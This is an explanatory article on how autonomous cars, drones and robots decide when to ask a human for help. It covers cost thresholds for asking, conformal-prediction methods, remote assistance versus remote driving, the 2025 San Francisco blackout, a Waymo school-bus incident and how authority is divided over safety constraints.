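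Police holding back traffic are harder still to represent. In a traffic break, patrol cars typically drive slowly across all the lanes to keep everyone behind them. The forbidden area is the road ahead of the patrol cars, so it moves with them, and only the officers' driving marks its edge. An autonomous car has to recognise this manoeuvre as an instruction, because a planner that models a patrol car only as a slow vehicle would classify overtaking it as legal and efficient.

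The UN rules require cars to have strategies to detect and respond to instructions from "road-safety agents". Examples in the draft guidance include orders not to overtake and to avoid a particular road. Instructions may come through lights, sirens, written signs or audio messages. For features with a fallback user, GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes handing control to that user as one acceptable response. A robotaxi with nobody at the wheel has to interpret the instruction itself or get help in time.

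It also has to do so early. A car travelling at 25 m/s that first recognises a line of cones 200 metres ahead will reach them in 8 seconds at that speed. In the earlier example, one lane change could take 20 seconds, so the car may have to stop in front of the cones. If it takes 2 seconds to decide, it has 150 metres left and needs to brake at about 2.1 m/s². Braking at that rate is comfortable for the passengers, but it leaves the car stopped in a freeway lane. If the car recognised the closure from 600 metres away, it would have time to change lanes.

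The car should therefore act before it is certain that a lane is closed. If wrongly entering a closed lane is 20 times as bad as needlessly avoiding an open one, the car should stay out whenever the probability of a closure exceeds 1 in 21, or about 5%. A few cones and a flashing sign may be enough evidence. At this threshold the car will avoid some open lanes, so it should respond to weak evidence by slowing down and changing lanes, and reserve a full stop for stronger evidence.

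Once one car meets a closure, the operator can also mark that stretch of road as closed for the rest of the fleet until someone confirms that it has reopened. Closure notices from road authorities would help before any car arrives. Cars still need to recognize closures themselves, because the first car may reach a closure before the notice arrives, and a traffic break can begin around a car that is already on the freeway.

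## Deciding when to ask a human

A car that has stopped for a cause its designers never considered needs a person to find out what happened. Engineers call handing over a decision in this way escalation, and a system often has good reason to do it long before it has to stop. The inspection drone could need a person for any of these reasons:

| Reason to ask | Example | What the person supplies |
|---|---|---|
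| The goal is proven infeasible | A, B and D together need 110 units of energy, and the drone may use 80 | A smaller mission or a larger battery |
| The system is unsure | Two buildings match the description of site D | A fact or a clearer instruction |
| The choice is one of values | The drone can photograph B or D, but not both | A preference |
| Only a human can give permission | Site C is in a closed zone | Authorisation |

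The system should first try to resolve uncertainty with better sensing or more computing, if it can do so easily. But it can't get a human's preference or permission this way. Even if a drone calculates a 99.9% chance that the authority would open a closed zone, it has to stay out until the authority opens it.

On the ground, the system can wait for the answer to any of these questions. In flight, it can continue while it waits if the next step is safe and useful whatever the answer. If the operator has insisted on A, for example, the drone can fly there while the operator chooses between B and D. If the current movement may be unsafe, the system must reach a safe state before asking. The car that detects cones ahead must slow down and change lanes before it contacts anyone, and a drone whose mission becomes infeasible in flight must secure its route home before asking what to do with the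 energy left over.

### The asking threshold

Let p be the probability that the system's intended action is wrong, H the harm if it is, and C the loss from asking, including the person's time and the delay. The expected loss is pH if the system acts without asking, and C if it asks, provided the person answers correctly. The system should therefore ask when pH > C, or equivalently when p > C/H.

If a wrong action does 1000 units of harm and asking a human does 8, the system should ask whenever its chance of being wrong exceeds 0.8%. A system that is 99% sure should still ask, because the expected harm of acting is 10.

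Irreversibility raises H. If someone could undo the error at a cost of 50, the threshold would be 16% instead of 0.8%. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that an early irreversible action also limits later corrections, so H should include the damage to the rest of the mission.

A slow answer raises C. If each minute of waiting adds 2 to C and a reply takes ten minutes, C is 28 and the threshold rises to 2.8%. The reply may also miss the deadline. Suppose waiting adds nothing to C, but a quarter of replies come too late and the system then has to give up a photograph worth 40. C is then 8 + 0.25 × 40 = 18, and the threshold is 1.8%.

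These calculations assume that the system must either act or ask, but often it can skip the action instead. If the photograph is worth only 5 and asking carries a penalty of 8, skipping the photograph is better than asking. The formula also shouldn't be used to decide whether to break a safety constraint, because a slow operator makes asking less worthwhile without making the action any safer.

### Estimating the chance of error

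In *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, Pathak and Krishna (2026) applied this kind of rule to a simulated robot arm that has just failed at a task. The arm can act on its own diagnosis or ask a person what went wrong. The right repair carries a penalty of 1, a wrong one adds 10, and a question adds 3. A script plays the person, naming the true cause 80% of the time, giving an unhelpful reply 15% of the time and naming a wrong cause 5% of the time.

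If the robot's diagnosis is right 40% of the time, the average penalty is 7.0 for acting and 5.4 for asking, so the robot should ask. At 80%, the penalties are 3.0 and 4.8, so it should act. The break-even point is about 59%. It rises to 82% if the penalty for the question itself is 1 and falls to 24% if that penalty is 6. If the penalty for the question is 10, the robot should never ask.

Pathak and Krishna tested six open vision-language models, and none adjusted how often it asked to the cost of a question. Qwen2.5-VL asked every time, whatever the cost, while Llama 3.2 asked in 19 to 29% of cases. The models' stated confidence didn't help either. On failed grasps, Qwen2.5-VL always reported 50 out of 100 and Cosmos-Reason2 always reported 100, even when its answer was that the cause could not be determined. These are small models, and the leading ones weren't tested. Still, a builder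 should measure how often a model is right on recorded cases and let a separate program apply the threshold for asking.

A robot should check its own sensors before asking a human, because they sometimes already provide the answer and reading them requires nothing from the operator. When an object slipped out of the gripper, a simple classifier identified the cause at most 55% of the time from camera images, but 99% of the time from the force sensors. Four of the six models also did better than always guessing the most common cause once they received the force data as ten lines of text.

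### How conformal prediction sets the cut-off

Conformal prediction turns a model's unreliable confidence scores into a rule for asking, with a known error rate under certain assumptions. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, introduced it for robots that plan with a language model. Their method, KnowNo, works as follows:

1. *List options.* The language model proposes four possible next steps. The program adds a fifth, "an option not listed here".
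2. *Score them.* The model answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right, and the program reads the probability it gives to each letter.
3. *Calibrate.* Before deployment, people label the right option in a set of example cases. Each case gets an error score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right option.
4. *Set the cut-off.* With N cases and an error target ε, the cut-off is the error score in position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, counting from the smallest.
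5. *Act or ask.* In a new case, the robot keeps every option whose error score is no higher than the cut-off. It acts if one option is left, and otherwise asks a person to choose.

With 19 calibration cases and a 10% error target, the cut-off is the 18th smallest score, because 20 × 0.9 = 18. If that score is 0.7, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.3. If the model gives two options probabilities of 0.55 and 0.35, both stay and the robot asks a human. If it gives them 0.75 and 0.15, only the first stays and the robot acts.

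The rule works because a new case from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 20 places when ranked by score with the 19 calibration cases. It therefore has a 90% chance of scoring no higher than the 18th-lowest calibration score. This holds even for a poor model, which gives the right options low probabilities. That raises the cut-off, so more options stay and the robot asks more often.

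Stricter targets require more cases. A 10% target requires at least 9, and a 0.8% target, the threshold in the earlier example, requires at least 124.

### What the guarantee covers

The right option is guaranteed to stay on the list in at least 90% of cases on average over all the calibration sets the builder might have drawn, but the rate for any one set can be lower. With 19 calibration cases, there is about a 42% chance that the true rate is below 90% and an 8% chance that it is below 80%. Ren and colleagues used 400 cases and tightened the cut-off so that they could be 99% confident of meeting the target with the set they had.

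The 10% is also an average over easy and hard cases. If the robot asks half the time and all its errors occur when it acts alone, 20% of its unsupervised actions are wrong. The method counts a misplaced cup the same as a fire in the microwave. A builder should therefore either calibrate irreversible actions separately with a stricter target or always require confirmation for them.

Several things can break the guarantee:

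- *A changed environment.* New cases have to come from the same source as the calibration cases. A drone calibrated in summer has no guarantee in snow. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that the underlying assumption is less plausible when a task has several steps, because each action changes what the robot sees next. Ren and colleagues deal with this by scoring each calibration task by its worst step, so the guarantee covers the whole task.
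- *A correct option missing from the list.* The fifth option is meant for this. If it stays on the list, the person can supply the missing action. If the model gives it too little probability, the robot may confidently choose among wrong options.
- *A wrong human answer.* The guarantee assumes that the person always picks correctly. If a robot asks about 67% of its tasks and the person is wrong 5% of the time, success falls by about 3 percentage points.

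It also assumes that the robot can carry out the chosen action and, in most versions, that the task is feasible. When no plan is acceptable, the method may still leave exactly one option on the list. The system should therefore first look for a proof that the task is infeasible, then use conformal prediction to choose among the remaining options.

### How often robots asked for help

Ren and colleagues tested the method on two real robots. One sorted toy food on a table according to a person's partly unstated preferences. The other received instructions in an office kitchen, such as "place the bowl in the microwave" when one of two bowls was metal.

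| Test | Target | Correct plans | Completed tasks | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table, with KnowNo | 75% | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps, 92% of trials |
| Table, never asking | None | 41% | 38% | Never |
| Kitchen, with KnowNo | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% of trials |
| Kitchen, never asking | None | 62% | 51% | Never |

The method met its targets for correct plans, but the robots asked for help in most trials, partly because the researchers deliberately made many of the instructions ambiguous. Under a simpler rule, which added options until their probabilities reached a fixed total, the robots asked for help 14 percentage points more often in both tests, measured per step in the tabletop test and per trial in the kitchen test.

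*Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (Wang, He and Kantaros, 2024) extends the method to teams of up to 15 simulated household robots that choose their actions in turn. With GPT-3.5, the robots needed help with 4.4% of decisions at a 90% target and 8.1% at a 95% target. With Llama 2-7b, a weaker model, they needed help with 25% and 40%. If ten robots each choose five actions, they make 50 decisions, so even a 4.4% rate means about two questions per mission.

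Later work has tried to reduce the number of questions or make each one more useful. In *CoFineLLM*, Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025) trained a small language model to leave fewer wrong options on the list. In a simulated grid world with a 95% target, the model asked for help on 9.7% of steps, compared with 12.7% after ordinary training. It completed half the missions without asking, up from 41%. It still produced correct plans 98% of the time when tested without recalibration on 80 missions in a different environment, but the new grid was much smaller, so this is weak evidence that the method tolerates change.

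Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, distinguish between a robot that doesn't know what the user wants and one that can't do it. The robot generates ten possible movements, predicts the outcome of each and describes it in words. A vision-language model then narrows down a list of these descriptions plus "none of the above". If several options remain, the robot asks a question. If only "none of the above" remains, a person takes over the controls, and the robot later learns from the correction.

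With the new method that Yuan and colleagues tested on a real robot arm, people had to intervene on 6% of steps when the robot sorted cups and 5% when it inserted a block. The rates were 16% and 26% with a method that asks for help when several copies of the robot's policy disagree, and 10% and 6% when a person watched constantly and stepped in at will. The comparison slightly favours the new method because the researchers counted each question as a single step, however long it took to answer.

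The most recent of these methods sets the cut-off by whether the whole task succeeds. In *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026) trained a predictor to estimate how far the robot's next movement will be from an expert's. They then ran complete tasks with each candidate cut-off and counted the failures. Suppose the user allows 20% of tasks to fail and 10 of 100 test runs do. If the true failure rate were 20%, 10 or fewer failures would occur only about 0.6% of the time, which is good evidence that the cut-off is acceptable. The test has to be stricter when there are many candidates, since one might pass by luck. The program then picks the passing cut-off that makes the robot ask a human least often.

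In simulation, this method met the success target in 11 of 12 combinations of model and task set. The robots asked for help at 21 to 49% of decision points on average, depending on the model. With the model that asked most, success rose from 63% without help to 72%. Asking just as often at random moments gave only 65.5%, so most of the gain came from choosing the right moments. The "expert" was another trained program that answered instantly, and few people would put up with being asked at half of all decision points. The cut-off also has to be recalibrated whenever the robot's stored examples change.

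### Asking before the answer is needed

Asking a question is less disruptive if the system can keep working until the answer comes. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) studies software agents that send their questions to the same person, and treats the burden of interrupting that person separately from the burdens of answering and waiting. An agent with other work to do can be better off asking early, because the person may reply before it runs out of work. It can also keep looking for an answer itself and withdraw the question if it finds one.

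Each failed search makes the next one less likely to succeed. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the records contain the answer, and each search finds it half the time if it is there. The first search has a 25% chance of success. If it fails, the second has a 17% chance, and if that fails, the third has a 10% chance. At some point the agent should stop searching and ask a human.

In 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, a policy that took all this into account had an average cost 18 to 31% lower than three standard rules for when to ask. The policy assumed that every answer was correct and that the agents knew the probabilities. The best order for answering the questions depended on all the tasks together, which matters for the operators' queues discussed in the next section.

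For the inspection drone, asking early means sending the question about B and D when it leaves for A, not when it arrives.

### What a request should contain

Suppose the drone reaches A at 10:00 with 80 units of energy and still has no reply. Hovering uses 1 unit a minute, so it can wait 5 minutes and still visit one more site. A useful request would contain:

- *The conflict.* Photographing both B and D and then landing would use 90 units. Only 60 are available above the reserve.
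- *The options and their consequences.* The drone can photograph D and not B, or B and not D, and land with at least 21 units either way. It can also fly home now with neither photograph and land with at least 56.
- *The deadline.* The operator has to reply by 10:04, which leaves a minute in hand.
- *The default.* If nobody replies, the drone will photograph D, which has gone longer without an inspection.

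The conflict should be the computed one. The deadline should come from the test of whether the drone has enough energy to end its flight safely, so the drone has to recalculate the deadline if the wind rises.

What the system should do when nobody replies depends on why it asked. If the drone asked a human to make a value judgment, it may continue with any option that is safe and within its instructions. If it asked for permission, it must treat silence as a refusal. For example, if it asks to enter the zone around C and nobody replies, it stays out. If the system asked because it was unsure about an irreversible action, it should not take that action, provided that waiting is safe.

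A yes-or-no question is quicker to answer but can hide the alternatives. *Robot-Initiated Specification Repair through Grounded Language Interaction* (Boteanu, Arkin and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot that asks such questions when its environment could prevent it from completing a task. The robot works out which assumption would make the task achievable, such as that a block will eventually appear, and asks the user to confirm it. The user doesn't need to understand the robot's capabilities. But a user who says yes just to get the robot moving may confirm a false assumption, so the robot should also say what will happen if the assumption is wrong.

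The wording of the question and the reply also affects how useful the reply is. Two models in Pathak and Krishna's study mostly asked the person to confirm or rule out a particular cause, and never just asked what had gone wrong. Replies were most useful when they repeated the wording of the listed options. When the scripted person instead described what had happened in everyday language, accuracy fell from 79% to 54% for one of the four models tested and from 77% to 48% for another. Letting the operator select an option avoids this problem, provided the list includes "none of these".

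### When people approve without looking

A system that asks too often may train people to approve whatever it proposes. Most of the experiments above can't show whether this happens, because the helper was a script, a trained program or a person whom the researchers assumed to answer correctly. If frequent questions lead the person to catch only a fraction c of the errors, then under the asking rule a question is worthwhile only when p > C/(cH). With the earlier harm of 1000 and cost of 8, the threshold rises from 0.8% to 1.6% if the person catches half the errors, and to 8% if they catch one in ten.

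Stricter targets can make this worse. When *CoFineLLM* raised the target from 85% to 96%, the share of steps on which its model asked for help rose from 1.0% to 13.3%, while the share of correct plans rose only from 97% to 99%. That gain assumes the person always answers correctly, and someone who had stopped reading the questions could easily cancel it out.

An autonomous system still needs to ask for help sometimes. *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* (2026) treats "missed support" as the central error, meaning that the agent acts alone when help would have improved the result. *Designing for Doubt* adds that an agent that silently goes ahead usually leaves no record of what it assumed, so nobody can check the decision later. If an action is easy to undo, the system can act and log its assumption, so the operator can focus on irreversible actions, permissions and value judgments.

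Builders can also make careless approval harder by asking operators to choose between B and D, which takes more thought than pressing a button marked "approve". To check whether operators are still reading the requests, a builder can occasionally insert one with a deliberately wrong proposal, block the system from carrying it out, and count how many operators approve it. That count gives an estimate of c. If c is low, the system should ask fewer questions, and approval should not be the only protection against a dangerous action.

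## What remote operators can decide, and how that goes wrong

When a driverless car needs a human to answer a question, it sends a request to a remote operator, who may be in another state or country. The operator sees the scene through the car's cameras, a fraction of a second late. How much that delay matters depends on whether the operator only advises the car or drives it.

### Remote assistance and remote driving

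In remote assistance, an operator answers a question or suggests a path, and the vehicle still drives itself. In remote driving, the operator steers and brakes. Seven US companies described their practices to Senator Edward Markey in early 2026, and six said they use only remote assistance. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, wrote that its trucks follow a suggestion only if they find a safe way to do so, and that nobody can steer or brake them remotely.

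Tesla allows remote driving as a last resort. According to Tesla's letter, an operator can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph (3 km/h) or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph (16 km/h). This lets Tesla move a badly placed car without waiting for a crew. Waymo has a tool that comes close to remote driving. It lets a specially trained operator move a stopped car from a lane of a fast road onto the shoulder at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles. As of February 2026, Waymo had used it only in training.

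A remote driver has to react to what is happening now, but the picture and the driver's commands both take time to arrive. If the picture takes 300 milliseconds and the command takes 80, a car at 10 m/s travels 3.8 metres during those two delays. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report on the companies' answers, cites research that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. For remote assistance, it found no research or federal standard limiting the delay. The companies' average one-way delays ranged from 100 to 300 milliseconds, and May Mobility, which runs driverless transit vehicles, reported a worst case of 500.

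About half of Waymo's operators work in the Philippines, where the median delay is 250 milliseconds, compared with 150 for those in the United States. Markey's office treats the difference as a safety risk, but for assistance, a tenth of a second is small next to the seconds an operator needs to look at the scene and answer. The office's stronger objection is that operators in the Philippines need a local driving licence but not a US one, although Waymo says it trains them on US road rules.

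Hans and Walter (2025), in *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving*, compared the two arrangements for a self-driving truck that travels mainly on highways:

| Situation | Better arrangement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Construction site or crash scene | Driving | The operator can drive the whole stretch without stopping the truck first |
| Several miles without usable lane markings | Driving | Assistance solves only one local problem at a time |
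| Weigh station or toll booth | Assistance is enough | The truck is stationary and the procedure is predictable |
| Sudden move by another road user | Neither | There is no time to involve a human |
| Snow covering a traffic light | Driving | People are better at interpreting unclear scenes |
| Choosing a route around a storm | Assistance | The decision involves no steering |
| Poor network coverage | Assistance | It tolerates delays and short gaps |

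The comparison is based on reasoning rather than trials, and Hans works for Vay, a company that develops remote driving. It also assumes that a vehicle must stop before an operator can assist it, but according to Waymo's letter, its cars keep driving while they wait and resolve the vast majority of their questions before anyone answers. The case for remote driving is therefore strongest for long stretches that the vehicle can't handle at all.

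### Driving where the car could not stop itself

Losing the link is also most dangerous on those stretches. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* gives the example of an automated car that reaches a construction site it can't drive through. A remote operator takes over, and the link fails halfway. The automated system wasn't designed for construction sites, so it may not find a safe place to stop there. Braking in a straight line instead is risky. Several of the same researchers had earlier simulated a remotely driven car with another vehicle behind it, and found a high probability of a rear-end collision even when the car braked no harder than a human would.

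The paper proposes that a vehicle should operate with a remote human only where it could still carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre without the link. These conditions define a separate operational design domain for remote operation. In the paper's example, the automated system can drive on a highway in dry weather. A remote operator can continue in rain because the vehicle can still stop itself safely. Neither may operate in snow, so a regulator could approve the route in summer and refuse it in winter.

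Suppose a remotely driven car takes half a second to notice that the link has failed and then brakes at 2 m/s². At 8 m/s it travels 4 metres before it brakes and 16 metres while braking, so it may continue only while its own sensors confirm that the next 20 metres are clear. Other researchers have proposed keeping such a "free corridor" ahead of the car. The corridor doesn't protect the car from traffic behind it, so on a busy road the car would also need somewhere to pull over.

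The proposal's main advantage is that the car's builders can test it. They can't guarantee a mobile network, which depends on other companies' towers and how many people are using them, but they can check whether the car stops safely when they unplug its modem. They should run this test in the middle of the construction site, because a car that stops safely on an open road may not do so among cones and workers.

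The main objection is that the proposal gives up much of what makes remote driving attractive. To find a safe place to stop in a construction site, a car needs many of the abilities it lacked when it called for help. According to the paper, such a stopping system would itself be a Level 4 system, one that handles its own failures without a human. Still, stopping is a smaller task than completing the trip, so a builder may be able to solve it first.

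The proposal has not yet had a trial, and one of its four authors works for Vay. The proposal leaves open whether operators could exceed the limit to rescue people in a disaster or a war zone. Germany's 2025 regulation on remotely driven vehicles already requires a function that performs a minimal risk manoeuvre, but it does not specify in detail how that function should work.

### The San Francisco blackout

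On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked an operator to confirm before crossing. The company had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was small, and they had worked in smaller outages.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published three days later, reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. But this time many cars requested confirmation at once, which created a backlog, and some of the resulting delays added to the congestion. When the city urged residents to stay off the streets, Waymo paused its service, told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves.

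The city held a hearing on 2 March 2026. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, more than 1,500 Waymo cars had stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes. That would be about half of the company's fleet across all six of its cities, so the count may include some cars more than once. In at least 63 cases, somebody had to retrieve a car by hand, and the city's emergency crews moved at least two. At least three cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

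The surge in requests also delayed answers on the hotline that emergency crews use to reach Waymo. In one case, city officials waited almost an hour for a response. A firefighter who needs a car moved therefore can't count on the hotline during such a surge.

Waymo apologised at the hearing and described several changes. Its cars now receive information about regional outages so they can cross dark signals more decisively. The company has also given its hotline dispatchers more training and set up a system to handle the most urgent problems first. It declined to tell the city how long its cars had blocked traffic, how many operators it has for each car, or when it would have the capacity to respond faster.

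The 7,000 crossings show that the cars could often deal with a dark signal, but Waymo hasn't published how many of those crossings an operator confirmed. Without that number, nobody outside the company can judge how safe it is to drop the checks.

Delayed answers may not explain every stalled car. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith considered two other possibilities: the outage might have cut the cars' wireless links, or the cars might have rejected everything the operators suggested. Smith also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. A system that treats each car separately may answer the car at the back of a jam first, even though that car can't move until the one in front does.

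### How a queue of questions grows

Suppose a fleet of 1,000 cars has 40 operators. Each car sends two requests an hour, and an operator takes a minute to answer each one. The operators receive about 33 requests a minute and can answer 40, so they are busy 83% of the time.

Then a power cut triples the requests to 100 a minute. The operators still answer 40, so the backlog grows by 60 a minute:

| Time since the power cut | Requests waiting | Wait for a new request |
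|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 60 | 1.5 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 300 | 7.5 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 600 | 15 minutes |

If power returned after ten minutes and requests fell back to normal, the operators could answer only about 7 more requests a minute than arrived, so they would need 90 minutes to clear the backlog.

The table is based on a constant 100 requests a minute. If cars instead stop and send no more requests while they wait for an answer, the backlog grows more slowly and levels off at 600. The other 400 cars then send 40 requests a minute, which is as many as the operators can answer. Three fifths of the fleet would be stopped in the road at any moment, and each car would wait about 15 minutes.

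The power cut gives all 1,000 cars the same reason to ask for help at the same time, but the forty operators can handle only 400 requests in ten minutes. Staffing based on averages would not have revealed this danger. If cars asked independently of one another, they would send about 333 requests in ten minutes and exceed 400 in only about one ten-minute period in 5,000, so forty operators would seem to be enough.

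This problem gets worse as a fleet grows. Random variations in requests become smaller relative to the total, so a company with 10,000 cars could keep its operators busy 95% of the time and still answer promptly on a normal day. If requests tripled for ten minutes, a new request would then wait about 18 minutes, and clearing the backlog would take about six hours.

A company can respond in several ways:

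- *Ask fewer questions.* Information about outages lets cars decide more for themselves. In the example, it would have to prevent 60% of the requests before the backlog stopped growing.
- *Answer many cars at once.* One operator could confirm that the signals are out across a district. This saves hundreds of answers, but a mistake would reach hundreds of cars.
- *Put urgent requests first.* Triage doesn't shorten the queue, but it stops a car that is blocking an ambulance from waiting behind 600 others.
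- *Reduce the number of cars.* Zoox's letter explains that the company, which runs robotaxis, makes fewer cars available when its operators are overloaded. It can also call in more operators or move requests to another centre.

Each car also needs a safe default for when no answer comes. If it can only wait in the intersection, every delay at the operations centre leaves it blocking the street. Smith says a system arguably doesn't qualify as Level 4 if it just pauses in an active lane while it waits, in a way no human driver would.

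No outsider can do this calculation for a real fleet, because all seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their vehicles ask for help. Waymo has about 70 operators on duty at a time for more than 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43. That figure overstates its capacity for any one kind of question, because each operator is allowed to answer only the kinds they have passed a test for. Motional reported that unusual stationary obstacles caused about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now cause about 6%, but these percentages don't show whether the total number of interactions has gone up or down.

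### A wrong answer about a school bus

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is showing its stop signals. By December 2025, when Waymo issued a recall, state officials had reported at least 19 illegal passes by its cars since the start of the school year, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). The recall updated the software of 3,067 vehicles, but the incidents continued.

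NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the US safety board's preliminary account of one such incident. On the morning of 12 January 2026, a Waymo car with no passengers came upon a school bus loading students on the other side of a street in Austin. The bus had its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop, and three others then drove past the bus.

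The car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An operator in Novi, Michigan, answered "No" after another vehicle had passed the bus. The car drove on while the stop arms were still out. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and there was no crash.

The car acted correctly until the remote operator gave it a wrong answer. Investigators have not yet determined why the operator made the mistake. The operator worked in the United States, so Waymo's use of overseas staff doesn't explain it. Other drivers going past may have made the stop signals look inactive, or the operator may have answered too quickly. Waymo measures its operators on correctness and handling time, and a long queue would add to the pressure to answer quickly.

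All seven companies assured Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. His office argues that the Austin incident casts doubt on this, and the incident does show a limit. A car can check a suggested path against what its sensors detect. In one of Waymo's examples, a car delays following an operator's path because a cyclist is about to cross it. But if a car needs an operator to tell it whether a bus has its signals on, its own sensors haven't determined this, so it has little to check the answer against.

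The car can still take its own estimate into account. Suppose its software puts the probability that the signals are on at 90%, and operators answer such questions correctly 99% of the time. After a "No", there is still an 8% chance that the signals are on:

(0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99) = 0.083.

That chance is far too high for driving past children, when the alternative is to wait a minute or two until the bus leaves. A second operator who independently answered "No" would reduce it to about 0.1%, but two people looking at the same unclear video can easily make the same mistake. A mistaken "Yes" would only have delayed the car, so an answer that lifts a safety constraint should need stronger evidence than one that keeps it.

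Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reported that the safety board has since expanded its investigation to include another illegal pass, which happened on 25 March. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expects the final report 12 to 24 months after the investigation opened.

Operators also do things a car can't. After a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, an operator in Novi called 911 and later directed the car to the curb, according to the NTSB. The need to decide when to move a car after it has hit someone is one of the best reasons to involve a human.

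Working conditions affect how well operators make such choices. *Risk Assessment for Remote Operation of Level 4 Automated Driving Systems* (Ma, Correa Jullian and colleagues, 2024) identifies 20 hazard scenarios for driverless fleets, arising from system failures, human errors and unsafe interactions. The paper makes the fleet's operator responsible for training, suitable working conditions and reliable links. Practices vary widely. May Mobility gives its remote staff a ten-minute break after every 75 minutes of work, while Aurora's remote staff work 12-hour shifts with breaks.

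### Who may lift a safety constraint

In Austin, the operator lifted a safety constraint by answering a factual question. People disagree about whether operators should also be able to lift one deliberately.

The French Ministry for Transportation's *Automated road transport systems* (2024), guidance without legal force, explains that French law allows a remote operator to tell the system to perform, change or interrupt a manoeuvre, to approve one that the system proposes, or to change the route. The system still does all the driving and must keep people safe while it follows the instruction. But the guidance accepts that an operator's action may prevail over the system's, and EU rules require tests in which a remote operator overrides the automated system. The US companies, by contrast, let the vehicle make the final decision.

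Remote "assistance" can give an operator more power than the word suggests. An appendix to the French guidance summarises a US industry document that lists temporary changes to driving policies and zones as examples of remote assistance. An operator who reopens a closed zone on the car's map removes a safety constraint without touching the steering. May Mobility's staff can approve moves outside the vehicle's pre-approved behaviour, although the vehicle must still validate them.

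The guidance advises more caution about letting operators change what the vehicle perceives. If an operator turns or zooms a camera that the automated system also uses, the system may misjudge its surroundings. The guidance therefore suggests allowing this only when the vehicle is stationary, unless the operator has separate cameras.

Each way of dividing authority has an argument for it and one against:

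| Arrangement | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| The vehicle may reject any instruction | A mistaken or malicious instruction can't steer it into someone it has detected | It may reject a correct instruction and go on blocking an ambulance |
| The operator may lift certain constraints | A person who understands the scene can get the vehicle out of it | One wrong answer removes the protection |
| The vehicle may exceed a limit and get approval afterwards | It can act when the link is down or there is no time to ask | Approval comes too late to prevent harm |

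Military forces have long delegated decisions to people who can't always ask for instructions. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue that close human control of each action doesn't suit increasingly autonomous military robots, and they propose extending mission command to these robots. Under mission command, a commander sets the intent, the desired outcome and a risk threshold, and subordinates decide how to achieve that outcome. They accept that machines meet some principles of mission command, including mutual trust, only in certain contexts. Mutual trust depends on competence at the assigned task.

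Suppose a commander allows a supply vehicle to take routes with up to a 5% chance of losing it. The bridge on its route closes while the link is down, and the only other route has an 8% risk. The vehicle is carrying medicine, so it takes that route, and the commander approves the decision afterwards. The medicine arrives in time, and a person has accepted responsibility for the risk.

The commander already knows how the trip ended, so it is easy to judge the risk by its outcome. If the commander approves every such trip, the threshold in practice becomes 8%, though nobody decided that it should. It would be better to write the exception in advance, allowing up to 8% when the link is down and the load is medical. The commander can check afterwards whether those conditions held.

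Approval after the fact is even harder to justify on public roads, because the people at risk are not under the operator's command. Such approval makes sense only in emergencies where every available action breaks some constraint and the vehicle has to choose before anyone can answer.

For other situations, a builder could divide authority according to who owns the constraint and how bad a mistake would be:

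| Safety constraint | Who may lift it | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Stay within the lane line | A trained operator | For one manoeuvre, with collision avoidance still active |
| Stay out of a closed road | The authority that closed it, through the operator | For a named stretch and a fixed time |
| Don't pass a school bus with its signals on | No remote operator | The car waits until the signals stop |
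| Don't hit anyone | Nobody | None |

The permission should expire automatically, so that a car doesn't keep using a closed road if someone forgets to restore the rule. The software should also enforce the list of constraints that operators may lift. If the only limit is in a handbook, a tired operator with 600 requests waiting will eventually lift the wrong constraint.

EU rules require a fully automated vehicle to record its requests to a remote operator and the operator's inputs. In the Austin case, such a record would contain the question and the answer "No", but would not explain the mistake. A useful record would also contain the images the operator saw, the operator's identity, the constraint that the answer lifted and what the vehicle did next. May Mobility records its operators' screens throughout their shifts. If investigators had a similar recording from Novi, they could see whether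 the bus's flashing lights were visible to the operator who answered.
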